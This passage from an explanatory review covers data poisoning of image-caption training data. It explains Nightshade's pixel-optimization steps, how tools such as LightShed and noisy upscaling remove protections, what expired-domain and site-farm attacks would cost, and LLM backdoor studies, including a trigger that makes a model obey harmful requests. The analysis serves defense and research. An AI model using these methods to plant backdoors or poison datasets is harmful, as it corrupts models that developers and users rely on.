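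An attacker can also attack the captioning model. Wu and colleagues altered pictures so that the model described them wrongly. The developer's own software then pairs each picture with a false caption. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies a different way of corrupting image generators, lists attacks through captioning models as an indirect route into the generators' training data. It also notes that developers are more likely to detect and filter poison when the text and image don't match. A CLIP-score check after captioning could therefore catch some of these pairs, unless the altered picture also misleads the checking model.

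The attack does not require access to the captioning model's inner workings. It succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft, which the researchers could only query. Wu and colleagues also tested defenses and found that some worked until the attacker adapted. They expect a "cat-and-mouse game" that lowers the quality of training data and makes image generators more expensive to develop.

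## Artists' poisoned images and the tools that undo them, 2023 to 2026

Researchers kept most of the poison in the previous experiments on their own computers, but artists have been posting altered pictures online since 2023 to stop image generators from learning from their work without consent. The two best-known tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade, come from one group at the University of Chicago. Glaze hinders the imitation of an artist's style, and Nightshade makes a generator confuse one concept with another. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded them almost nine million times by mid-2025. The technical contest is much the same as before, although here the poisoner is protecting property and the trainer wants to get past the protection.

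### How Nightshade alters a picture

A model poisoned with Nightshade may produce a cat when a user asks for a dog. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, first tried the crude way of doing this, which is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. A filter that compared pictures with captions found 89% of those pairs. Nightshade therefore keeps the dog and the true caption, and changes only how a generator reads the picture:

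1. It collects captions about dogs and draws at random from the 5,000 that a text encoder places closest to the word "dog".
2. It asks a public image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times.
3. It takes the real dog picture that belongs to each caption and adjusts the pixels until the generator's image encoder reads it much like one of the cats.

If F(x) is the encoder's output for the dog picture x, a is the cat picture and δ is the change to the pixels, the third step looks for the δ that minimizes

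‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(size(δ) − p, 0)

The first term is the remaining distance between the two encodings. The second, weighted by α, penalizes the visible change only when it exceeds a budget p. Each picture took 94 seconds on average.

The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells artists to choose a single word for the main subject of each picture and put it in the alt text or a nearby caption. According to the developers' website, as quoted by MediaNama (2024), Nightshade's effect survives cropping, compression and added noise, and its changes to an image are most visible on flat colors and smooth backgrounds.

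### How many pictures it takes

Image generators learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share of them show any given concept. Shan and colleagues found that in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B containing 600 million image-caption pairs, more than 92% of nouns each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the pictures. Poison aimed at one concept therefore has to outweigh only the unpoisoned pictures of that concept and closely related concepts.

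The Nightshade paper tested poisoned images on four generators. One was trained from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, and three existing models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) were each updated with 100,000 new pairs. The targets were 91 objects and 30 art styles. With 50 Nightshade pictures of a concept in the training data, 70 to 80% of the images the models produced for that concept showed something else. With 200, more than 84% did. It took 500 to 1,000 mislabeled pictures to have about the same effect.

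The counts are low partly because the training runs were small. If a typical concept was as common in the 100,000 new pairs as in the models' original data, the new pairs included only about 160 unpoisoned pictures related to it. A hundred poisoned ones would then have made up more than a third of the pictures related to that concept.

In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed was about 2% of the number of clean ones. At that rate, poisoning a generator trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic would take about 1,400 pictures for "alien", 12,500 for "dragon" and almost 400,000 for "portrait". The patch backdoors of Carlini and Terzis depended much less on the size of the dataset, because clean pictures don't contradict a planted patch in the way that clean pictures of dogs contradict the idea that dogs look like cats.

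Several other results favor the artist. Pictures made with one generator's encoder still poisoned the other generators 72 to 90% of the time. A Stable Diffusion 2 model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean pairs. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky", so a user could not avoid the damage by rewording the request. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL got worse at drawing everything, but those 25,000 pictures would have been a fifth of a typical update.

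### Filters that had never seen Nightshade

Shan and colleagues planted 300 pictures per concept and tried several defenses, four of which are in the table. Each of the three filters also flagged about 10% of the unpoisoned pairs.

| Defense | Poisoned pictures found | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove pairs with unusually high training loss | 47% | less than 5% |
| Remove pairs whose picture and caption match poorly | 47% | less than 4% |
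| Look for unusual gradients | less than 32% | not reported |
| Replace every caption with a machine-written one | not applicable | less than 6% |

A filter that finds 47% of 300 pictures leaves 159, which is more than the attack needs. If the researchers had planted only 100, the filter would have left 53, and the attack would probably still have worked most of the time.

Comparing picture and caption fails because CLIP-type models mostly register what a picture shows, while a generator's encoder has to preserve enough fine detail to rebuild it. New captions fail for the same reason, since the captioning software still identifies the picture as a dog. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a trainer might build a matching model closer to the generator's encoder, and left that for later work. They also assumed that the trainer could run Nightshade, but none of the four defenses in the table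 was trained on its output.

### LightShed

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a defense that learns from examples. They ran the public tools on their own pictures and trained a model on the clean and altered versions. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the added pattern differs from picture to picture, but "it's still the same process that is applied".

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains how LightShed works. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version, learns to reproduce only the pattern that a tool has added to a picture. LightShed computes the entropy of this output, a measure of how much information it contains, and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts the pattern from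 the picture.

In the published test, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, artists would have to get about 500,000 poisoned pictures of one concept into a trainer's collection for 100 to go undetected. But Nightshade's developers had not yet had a chance to respond to LightShed, so the figure is comparable to the early detection rates of web spam classifiers.

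Shan and colleagues argued that even a perfect detector would serve artists, because a trainer who throws out every flagged picture no longer trains on their work. That argument fails if the trainer can remove the poison and use the picture. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed removes the poison effectively. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research, which slows both trainers who want to use it and artists who want to test their pictures against it.

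Secrecy gives artists little protection. The University of Chicago guide advises them not to label pictures as poisoned, because trainers would then filter those pictures out, and the group keeps Glaze's code closed to make adaptive attacks harder. But a trainer can still download the tools and produce thousands of examples. Martin and colleagues also found that using both tools on one picture makes the added pattern easier to detect.

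### Glaze and the imitation of a style

Glaze is aimed at a smaller opponent, the forger who copies an artist's pictures from the web and fine-tunes a public generator on them, training it a little further until it imitates the style. Ten to twenty pictures may be enough. *Glaze* (2023) describes a way to alter the pictures so that the generator learns a different style. For example, the model may process a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting by Jackson Pollock.

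Glaze works best when most of the pictures an imitator trains on are protected, so that they don't have to outweigh millions of unprotected ones. It is a poor substitute for Nightshade, because Shan and colleagues needed 800 pictures to poison a concept with Glaze, about as many as with false captions.

A removal tool called IMPRESS appeared within the year. The Glaze team objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that the tool had little effect for artists who were not already famous enough to be in the generator's original training data. They also criticized the tool's evaluation and found that it damaged imitations made from clean pictures.

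Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) designed the test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* to meet such objections. They took 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists and protected them with Glaze or one of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They did not test Nightshade. They then tried four ways of removing the protection and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the resulting pictures.

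The most successful method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a public program. That program was trained on noisy pictures, so it removes the noise and much of the protection with it.

Paid online workers compared each forgery with one made from unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, they would prefer each kind half the time. With noisy upscaling, they preferred the forgery from protected pictures in more than 40% of comparisons for the median artist, regardless of the protection tool. The average was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, so fame made no visible difference.

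Glaze often failed even when no one tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues made forgeries directly from Glaze-protected pictures, and workers preferred these forgeries in 30% of comparisons, although the developers' evaluation implied a limit of about 10%. The likely reason is that the new study used a different fine-tuning script, and artists cannot control which script a forger uses.

The workers were not artists. Protection varied a great deal among the ten artists, and ten are too few to show which styles are safest. But the forgers in this test used only standard tools, most of which were older than the protections.

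The Glaze team at the University of Chicago confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. They pointed out that upscaling replaces many of the artist's pixels with guesses, which particularly damages faces and textured or high-contrast work. They released version 2.1 with changes to counter the attack. Hönig and colleagues replied in their paper that the update could not help pictures already published with an older version.

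Removal has since become even easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". This defeated six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defenses against deepfakes, though none of the eight case studies involved concept poisoning. In a user study of pictures protected with Mist, the method gave better results than LightShed. The researchers tried two schemes for designing protections that would survive it, and both failed. Newer and larger models removed more of the protection, which suggests that such protections will keep getting weaker as image generators improve.

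Cleaning still takes far less computing for a forger, who has a few dozen pictures, than for the trainer of a large generator, who has hundreds of millions. Running an image-editing model on all of those would take far more computing than scoring them with CLIP. A trainer would probably run a fast detector first and clean or discard only the images it flags.

### The argument that the trainer moves last

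Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues predicted much of this in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), before Glaze existed. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, tools that alter photographs of a person's face so that a recognition system trained on them won't recognize the person in new, unaltered photographs. Their argument depends on the order of moves. A user has to choose an alteration before publishing a photograph and can't change it once someone has scraped it, while the trainer chooses a method afterward and can choose again every year.

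One way the trainer can use this advantage is to run the public tool on other people's photographs and train a model to treat the clean and altered versions alike. The tools raised an ordinary model's error rate for protected users from 8% to between 55 and 77%, but protected users were no harder for the adapted model to recognize than anyone else. A separate detector found 99.8% of the altered photographs, close to LightShed's later result for Nightshade.

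The other way to defeat these tools is to wait for a newer model, which can work even for someone who doesn't know the tools exist. Fawkes 1.0, released in April 2021, caused a 100% error rate in the model it was designed to fool. It failed against MagFace, a recognition model published a month earlier, and against a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the fine-tuned CLIP. The alterations exploit peculiarities of particular encoders, which a new encoder may not share.

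Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that there could be no arms race. If a better version of the tool comes out, the trainer can ignore new photographs and use those collected earlier, since faces change slowly. In one test, a user altered half of the photographs with an old version of Fawkes and half with the new one. The new version alone always defeated the target model, but the mixture produced an error rate of only 6%.

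The Glaze team at the University of Chicago accepts that its tool is "not a permanent solution" and cites this argument. In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the team compared Glaze to antivirus software and email spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. Temporary protection can indeed be useful, because an artist who keeps forgers away for a year may keep a year's commissions. But a spam filter that fails next year doesn't release the messages it blocked this year, while a removal tool invented next year also works on every protected picture that a forger has saved.

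### When poison is renewed or goes unnoticed

The trainer has the last move only on pictures already downloaded. An artist who controls a web address on LAION's list can replace the picture there with a newly protected version before the next user downloads it. A hash check would reveal the change, but the trainer would then have to discard the picture or find an older copy in an archive.

Updating the poison also works better when trainers need new data. A trainer who wants pictures of dogs can use a collection from before 2023, but no such collection exists for a product launched this year or for the work of an artist who has used the latest tool from the start. The trainer can wait for a filter that handles the new material, but the generator becomes outdated during the wait. Each new version of the poison may therefore gain its users some time. The facial recognition argument largely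 rules out this benefit for faces, because they stay the same.

A trainer can also find the right filter only after the model has been poisoned. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and they expected a company with a poisoned model to have few options besides reverting to an older version. LightShed appeared about a year and a half after Nightshade's release, so any generator trained in between had to rely on other defenses. A later filter also doesn't repair copies of a public model that people have already downloaded.

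Waiting for a better model should work less well against a patch backdoor than against Fawkes, because the connection between patch and caption is present in the data, and larger models learned it more reliably in Carlini and Terzis's tests. Adapting is also harder if the attacker has not released a tool, since the trainer then has no supply of examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that a tool could make secret random choices for each user, so that examples from one user don't help the trainer against another, but they knew of no tool that did this.

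A trainer who doesn't know about the poison has no reason to look for a new filter. Successful concept poisoning is easy to notice, because ordinary users ask for dogs and get cats. A backdoor can stay hidden much longer, as the accidental one in Conceptual Captions did.

Nobody appears to have shown that Nightshade or Glaze has damaged a generator in public use. The download figures don't show how many altered pictures artists posted, how many of these depicted the same concept, or how many ended up in a training set. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about their method before publishing it, which gave them time to prepare. Since companies rarely disclose their training data or filters, outsiders can't tell whether the poison failed, was too sparse to matter, or never reached the models.

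## What carries over from search spam to caption data, and what does not

Several writers have compared data poisoning with web spam, though most were thinking of text. The vgel.me blog post *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, from the early days of chatbots, predicts that influencing language models will become at least as important as SEO, an industry that "even Google hasn't been able to defeat". The blogger argues that anyone can publish text that ends up in training data, and that AI companies screen for low-quality text rather than for attackers.

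Search Engine Journal's *AI Poisoning* likens AI companies to Google in its early years, before it had built its defenses. Its writer, Reza Moaiandin, co-founded an SEO agency and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but he concedes two points that weaken the comparison. Someone who fills the web with claims that the moon is made of cheese can't control how an AI company filters those pages or weighs them against accurate ones. He also thinks two decades of Google's penalties have made search spam rarely worth the effort.

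Tang and colleagues write that the paid articles they studied share the objective of search spam but not its mechanism. A spammer has to build or break into websites and link them together, while a GEO firm only has to publish on platforms that search engines already trust. Caption poisoning differs even more from search spam, because the attacker does not need a high search ranking or any readers.

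| | Web spam | Caption poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to the attacker | Rankings, every day | A trained model, often months later |
| Gain | Sales and commissions from visitors | Often unclear |
| Bad data needed | More spam reaches more searchers | From 3 to about 1,000 surviving pairs per target in experiments |
| Undoing the damage | Demote the page | Repair or retrain every copy of the model |
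| Defender | The company that runs the search engine | Dataset builders, toolmakers and model trainers |

### Old domains and recognizable crawlers

Buying expired domains carries over almost unchanged. Whoever buys a lapsed domain gains the trust that other people's systems still place in it. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have already bought the old domains of closed banks, taken over email addresses at lapsed domains, and spread malicious software through domains from which other websites still loaded scripts. Attackers can exploit lists of image addresses in the same way.

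A search company can lower an old domain's score after a sale because it keeps recomputing scores, whereas a published dataset keeps listing the domain's addresses. But a sale leaves a trace in public registration records, which Carlini and colleagues used to search for real attacks. People who download a dataset could use the same records to skip every domain registered after the list was made. This would probably discard much less good data than checking exact hashes, which rejects even a resized picture on its original domain. It would miss hacked sites, and might wrongly drop sites whose owners had briefly let their registration lapse.

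Cloaking carries over too, because bulk downloads are as easy to recognize as crawlers. The developers of img2dataset could change the browser signature that identifies their tool, but an attacker who owned several listed domains could still watch for requests that arrive in the order of the list.

### What a farm of agreeing sites would cost

For new crawls of the web, where hashes do not help, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if many websites carry it. They compare this to reaching agreement among strangers in systems such as blockchains, and leave the details to future work.

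The proposal counts each site that repeats an image-caption pair as a vote for that pair, much as PageRank counts links as votes for a page. A poisoner could therefore build the equivalent of a link farm by making new sites that all publish the same pairs.

Suppose a dataset builder accepts a pair if it appears on at least m sites, each with its own domain, and an attacker wants to get n pairs accepted. The attacker doesn't need n × m domains, because each site can carry all n pairs. If a domain costs $10 a year, the bill for domains is

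cost = $10 × m

however many pairs the attacker plants. A threshold of 10 sites would cost $100 to meet, and a threshold of 100 sites $1,000. Raising the bill to $60,000 would take a threshold of 6,000 sites, which hardly any honest picture could meet. The attacker would also have to pay for hosting and get the sites crawled, but copying the same 1,000 pairs to each site is trivial for a script. A link farm has to compete with other farms for the top of the ranking, whereas this farm can stop growing once it reaches m.

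If the dataset builder counts every host name as a separate site, an attacker needs only one domain, because its owner can create host names for free, as spammers did. Counting only exact copies of a picture also favors the attacker over honest publishers, who often resize or crop the pictures they reuse.

Publishing firms already sell repetition of this kind for text. In the GEO network that Tang and colleagues studied, one template for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. The ranking of one bicycle brand as the "king" of its market appeared in article titles from 107 accounts on Bilibili alone. That claim would pass a threshold of 100 if each account counted as a separate source, but it would fall far short if each platform counted only once, though copies on news portals and other sites would add some votes.

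Tang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from repetition. They advise the companies behind AI assistants to treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence, for example by merging near-identical titles and copies on different sites before the assistant writes its answer. A builder could combine the two ideas by counting only repetitions from independent sources. But legitimate pictures are also copied, as when many shops use a manufacturer's photograph with its original description. The builder would have to work out who controls each site, which is close to the old problem of detecting link farms.

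Another remedy would be to weight each vote by a trust score like TrustRank. New domains without links from trusted sites would then add nothing, so the attacker would have to hack or buy established sites, which would make an attack considerably more expensive. The weighting would also exclude pictures from the many honest sites that nobody links to, on top of the pictures that appear on only one site.

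### When the attacker finds out

A spammer who changes a page can check its ranking the next day. Attempts to influence AI answers through search can show results just as quickly. The Schneier on Security post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among tech reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page from the web rather than learning the claim in training, since companies don't retrain their models that fast.

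A caption poisoner learns much less than a search spammer, and learns it later. The attacker can see in a purchased domain's log when somebody downloads the planted pictures, but not whether the pictures passed the trainer's filters. To learn more, the attacker needs the trainer to finish a model and let outsiders query it, which may take months or never happen. Even then, if the attack fails, the attacker doesn't know whether the filters removed the image-caption pairs or the model failed to learn from them.

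Attackers can make up for some of this by testing their poison on models they train themselves. The blogger at vgel.me added copies of an answer recommending an invented hacking app to about 52,000 examples used to fine-tune a small language model. Ten copies did not work reliably, but 100 did. Each run took about 45 minutes on a rented graphics card that cost $0.80 an hour. Training a CLIP-type model takes longer, about 100 GPU hours for the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, according to Carlini and Terzis. At a similar hourly price that would be around $80, so a patient amateur could afford several attempts. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers will also run the public filtering tools on their own material before they post it.

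Search companies keep their ranking formulas secret but show the results to everyone. The LAION team published its full method for building the dataset, but the models trained on the data came out much later. An attacker can therefore prepare carefully for a public dataset, although a small-scale test may not predict what happens in a large model. When a company keeps its data and filters private, the attacker knows neither the method nor the results. The tests of TraceGuard assumed an adaptive attacker who knew exactly how the filter worked. That assumption is reasonable for public datasets but probably too pessimistic for private ones.

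Slow feedback should also slow adaptation. The attackers in the drug searches recovered a little over two months after Panda, and they could check their results every day in that time. A poisoner who needs several tries, and has to wait for a new model after each, could take years to adapt as much.

### Who gains from a poisoned model

Spammers earn money from visitors and can count it. It is harder to say what a caption poisoner would earn. Carlini and Terzis justified publishing their attack in 2021 partly by saying that, as far as they knew, nobody yet used the models it targeted for anything critical to security. They still thought it likely that at least one person would try to poison data that anyone can contribute to.

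Moaiandin suggests a commercial motive for poisoning a model, such as making it tell shoppers that a rival's main product has failed safety standards. But a company willing to do this could instead buy articles aimed at AI assistants and check the assistants' answers within days. As long as that works, poisoning training data is slower and less certain. This may partly explain why the GEO trade exists and no comparable trade in caption poisoning has come to light.

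Other attackers don't expect to earn anything. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes data poisoning as a form of protest meant to make future models less useful. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) treats it as a threat to national security. Hershkovitz points out that propaganda and fake accounts work only if people look at them, while users of a poisoned model may encounter only the effects of the manipulated material.

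Attackers' motives affect how far the spam record applies, because many defenses against spam work by reducing its profits. The GR network of hacked sites, for example, shrank after its best-paying customers disappeared. A protester or an intelligence service would not stop for lack of revenue. But without revenue, few people work on evasion full time and sell their tools to others, as spammers did. Caption data may therefore face fewer attackers than search does, but they may be harder to discourage.

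### Whether larger datasets dilute the poison

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, datasets would become harder to poison as they grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They trained 72 models in total, including variations in the amount of text and three repetitions of each setup.

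The planted backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers measured success by how much less predictable a model's output became after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

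The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in two further experiments. In one, a backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because the attacker has more places to plant documents but doesn't need to plant more.

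Carlini and Terzis had found something similar for images, where 300 patched pictures worked equally well in their small and large datasets. Both studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends little on the size of the dataset.

There are several reasons not to apply the figure of 250 to caption data:

- The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long. A caption is usually one sentence, and it has to teach the model a link to a picture.
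- Producing gibberish is a simple behavior. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex ones would take more documents.
- The image experiments on dilution stopped at 3 million pairs, and the one test on LAION-400M did not try fewer than 1,000 pictures per target.
- Concept poisoning of the Nightshade kind does need more pictures as the dataset grows.

A larger dataset therefore does little to protect against backdoors or, as far as anyone has tested, against targeted poisoning. It does help against attempts to change what a common word means.

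### How good a filter would have to be

If size doesn't dilute the poison, the burden falls on filters. Suppose n planted pairs have to survive for an attack to work, and a filter's recall is r. A share 1 − r of the planted pairs survives, so the attacker has to plant

n/(1 − r)

pairs. The table uses n = 1,000, the number of pictures per target in the test on LAION-400M. It compares the result with the roughly 204,000 pictures in that dataset that an attacker could have taken over for $1,000.

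| Filter recall | Pairs to plant | Share of the 204,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 49% |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 490% |

A filter would need a recall of more than 99.5% to make the attack cost more than $1,000. The numbers in the middle column are averages, so with a recall of 90%, an attacker who plants 10,000 pairs has about an even chance that at least 1,000 survive. Planting 10,500 would raise that chance to about 95%.

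The calculation assumes that the filter catches each planted pair independently of the others, that all the purchased pictures have suitable captions, and that neither side adapts.

The assumption about captions greatly overstates what someone who buys domains can do. That attacker can't write captions and has to find existing ones that mention the target. Shan and colleagues found that most nouns each appear in less than 0.04% of captions in LAION-Aesthetic. If the same is true of the 2.9 million LAION-400M pictures on expired domains, most nouns appear in fewer than about 1,200 of their captions. The attacker could then find 1,000 suitable pictures for some of these nouns, but not 10,000 for any of them. A filter that caught 90% of poisoned pictures after the download would leave only 1,000 of every 10,000, which would put most targets out of reach at any price. It would do much less against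 someone who publishes new pages with new captions, although those pairs would first have to get into the dataset.

Planted pairs are not independent either, because the attacker makes them all for the same purpose. A filter that recognizes one may recognize the rest, and a shared pattern is easier to detect when more pairs have it. Almost any check for near-duplicates would catch a million copies of one picture. If the attacker has to plant more pairs, the filter's recall can therefore rise, but the formula treats recall as fixed.

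Attackers can benefit from adapting to a defense. TraceGuard's recall fell to 12.7% when one attacker alternated between two wordings. At that recall, about 1,000 of 1,150 planted pairs would remain. But a disguise can also weaken the attack, as it did with BadCLIP++, and so raise n, the number of pairs the attack needs.

Graf and colleagues use the same arithmetic for planted comments, and their measurements show that a filter can remove most of the poison without distinguishing it from ordinary text. Among pages whose comments had survived text extraction, the filters discarded 94.5% of those with planted comments and 92.8% of those with ordinary ones. Such a filter hardly changes the poisoned share of the data. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, the filter still forces the attacker to post many more comments, but it also discards nearly the same proportion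 of honest text.

In search, removing 99% of spam is close to a complete success. If 10,000 of a million spam pages remain, most people will see none of them, and anyone who does can ignore them. The harm falls roughly in proportion to the amount of spam. In a poisoned model, the harm depends on whether enough planted image-caption pairs survive. Removing 99% of 50,000 pairs leaves 500, which may be too few to have any effect, but if there were 200,000 to begin with, 2,000 remain and every user of the model has the same backdoor.

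### Undoing the damage

A search company can demote a bad page as soon as it finds it, but correcting a page does not change copies already saved as training data. Wikipedia's editors, for example, undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. AI developers, however, usually train on complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia made twice a month when Carlini and colleagues studied it. The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach most articles.

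An attacker could vandalize a Wikipedia article shortly before it was copied, and the copy would keep the false text even if an editor removed it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, though bans and limits on rapid editing would have reduced the figure. They proposed delaying each copy's release by a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, which would catch 90% of the vandalism instead of 50%. Builders of caption datasets could also delay publication, but this helps only if someone checks the pictures, and most websites have no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors.

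Removing the planted pairs from the dataset does not repair a model that has already been trained on them. Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, though it did so slowly in the tests by Souly and colleagues. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give a finished language model. For CLIP-type models, CleanCLIP can repair much of the damage if the trainer has enough clean pairs. Retraining from scratch on clean data is the surest remedy, but it is expensive.

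Souly and colleagues are more hopeful, because the trainer acts after the attacker and can inspect both the dataset and the finished model. This helps only if the trainer actually inspects them. Users help a search company by complaining about bad results, but almost nobody will complain about a backdoor they never trigger.

### Who is responsible for the defense

Google runs its crawler, index and ranking itself, and it loses users if the results get worse. With a public caption dataset, one group compiles the list, another maintains the download tool, and many others train models. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a chain of implicit trust, in which people who train models rely on everyone before them to deliver the right data. They suggest public logs of each dataset's contents, so outsiders could notice if different users received different versions.

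Companies that collect their own image-caption pairs and sell access to their models are in a position closer to Google's, because they control the whole process and could lose customers. But a hidden backdoor doesn't hurt them until someone finds or uses it, while a strict filter makes the model worse immediately.

Changes by a few central software suppliers could still have a large effect. Graf and colleagues found that WordPress, a program for running websites, powered about 85% of the pages with comment sections in their sample. They recommend that site owners require registration and limit how fast visitors can post. New default settings in WordPress could bring such measures to many sites at once. The nofollow label spread similarly, through the makers of blogging software.

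Search engines lost little of value by adopting the nofollow label, whereas hash checks discard many good pictures, and the people who would lose those pictures are seldom the ones a poisoned model would harm. Carlini and colleagues explain that LAION-400M's hashes are optional because many people "prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".
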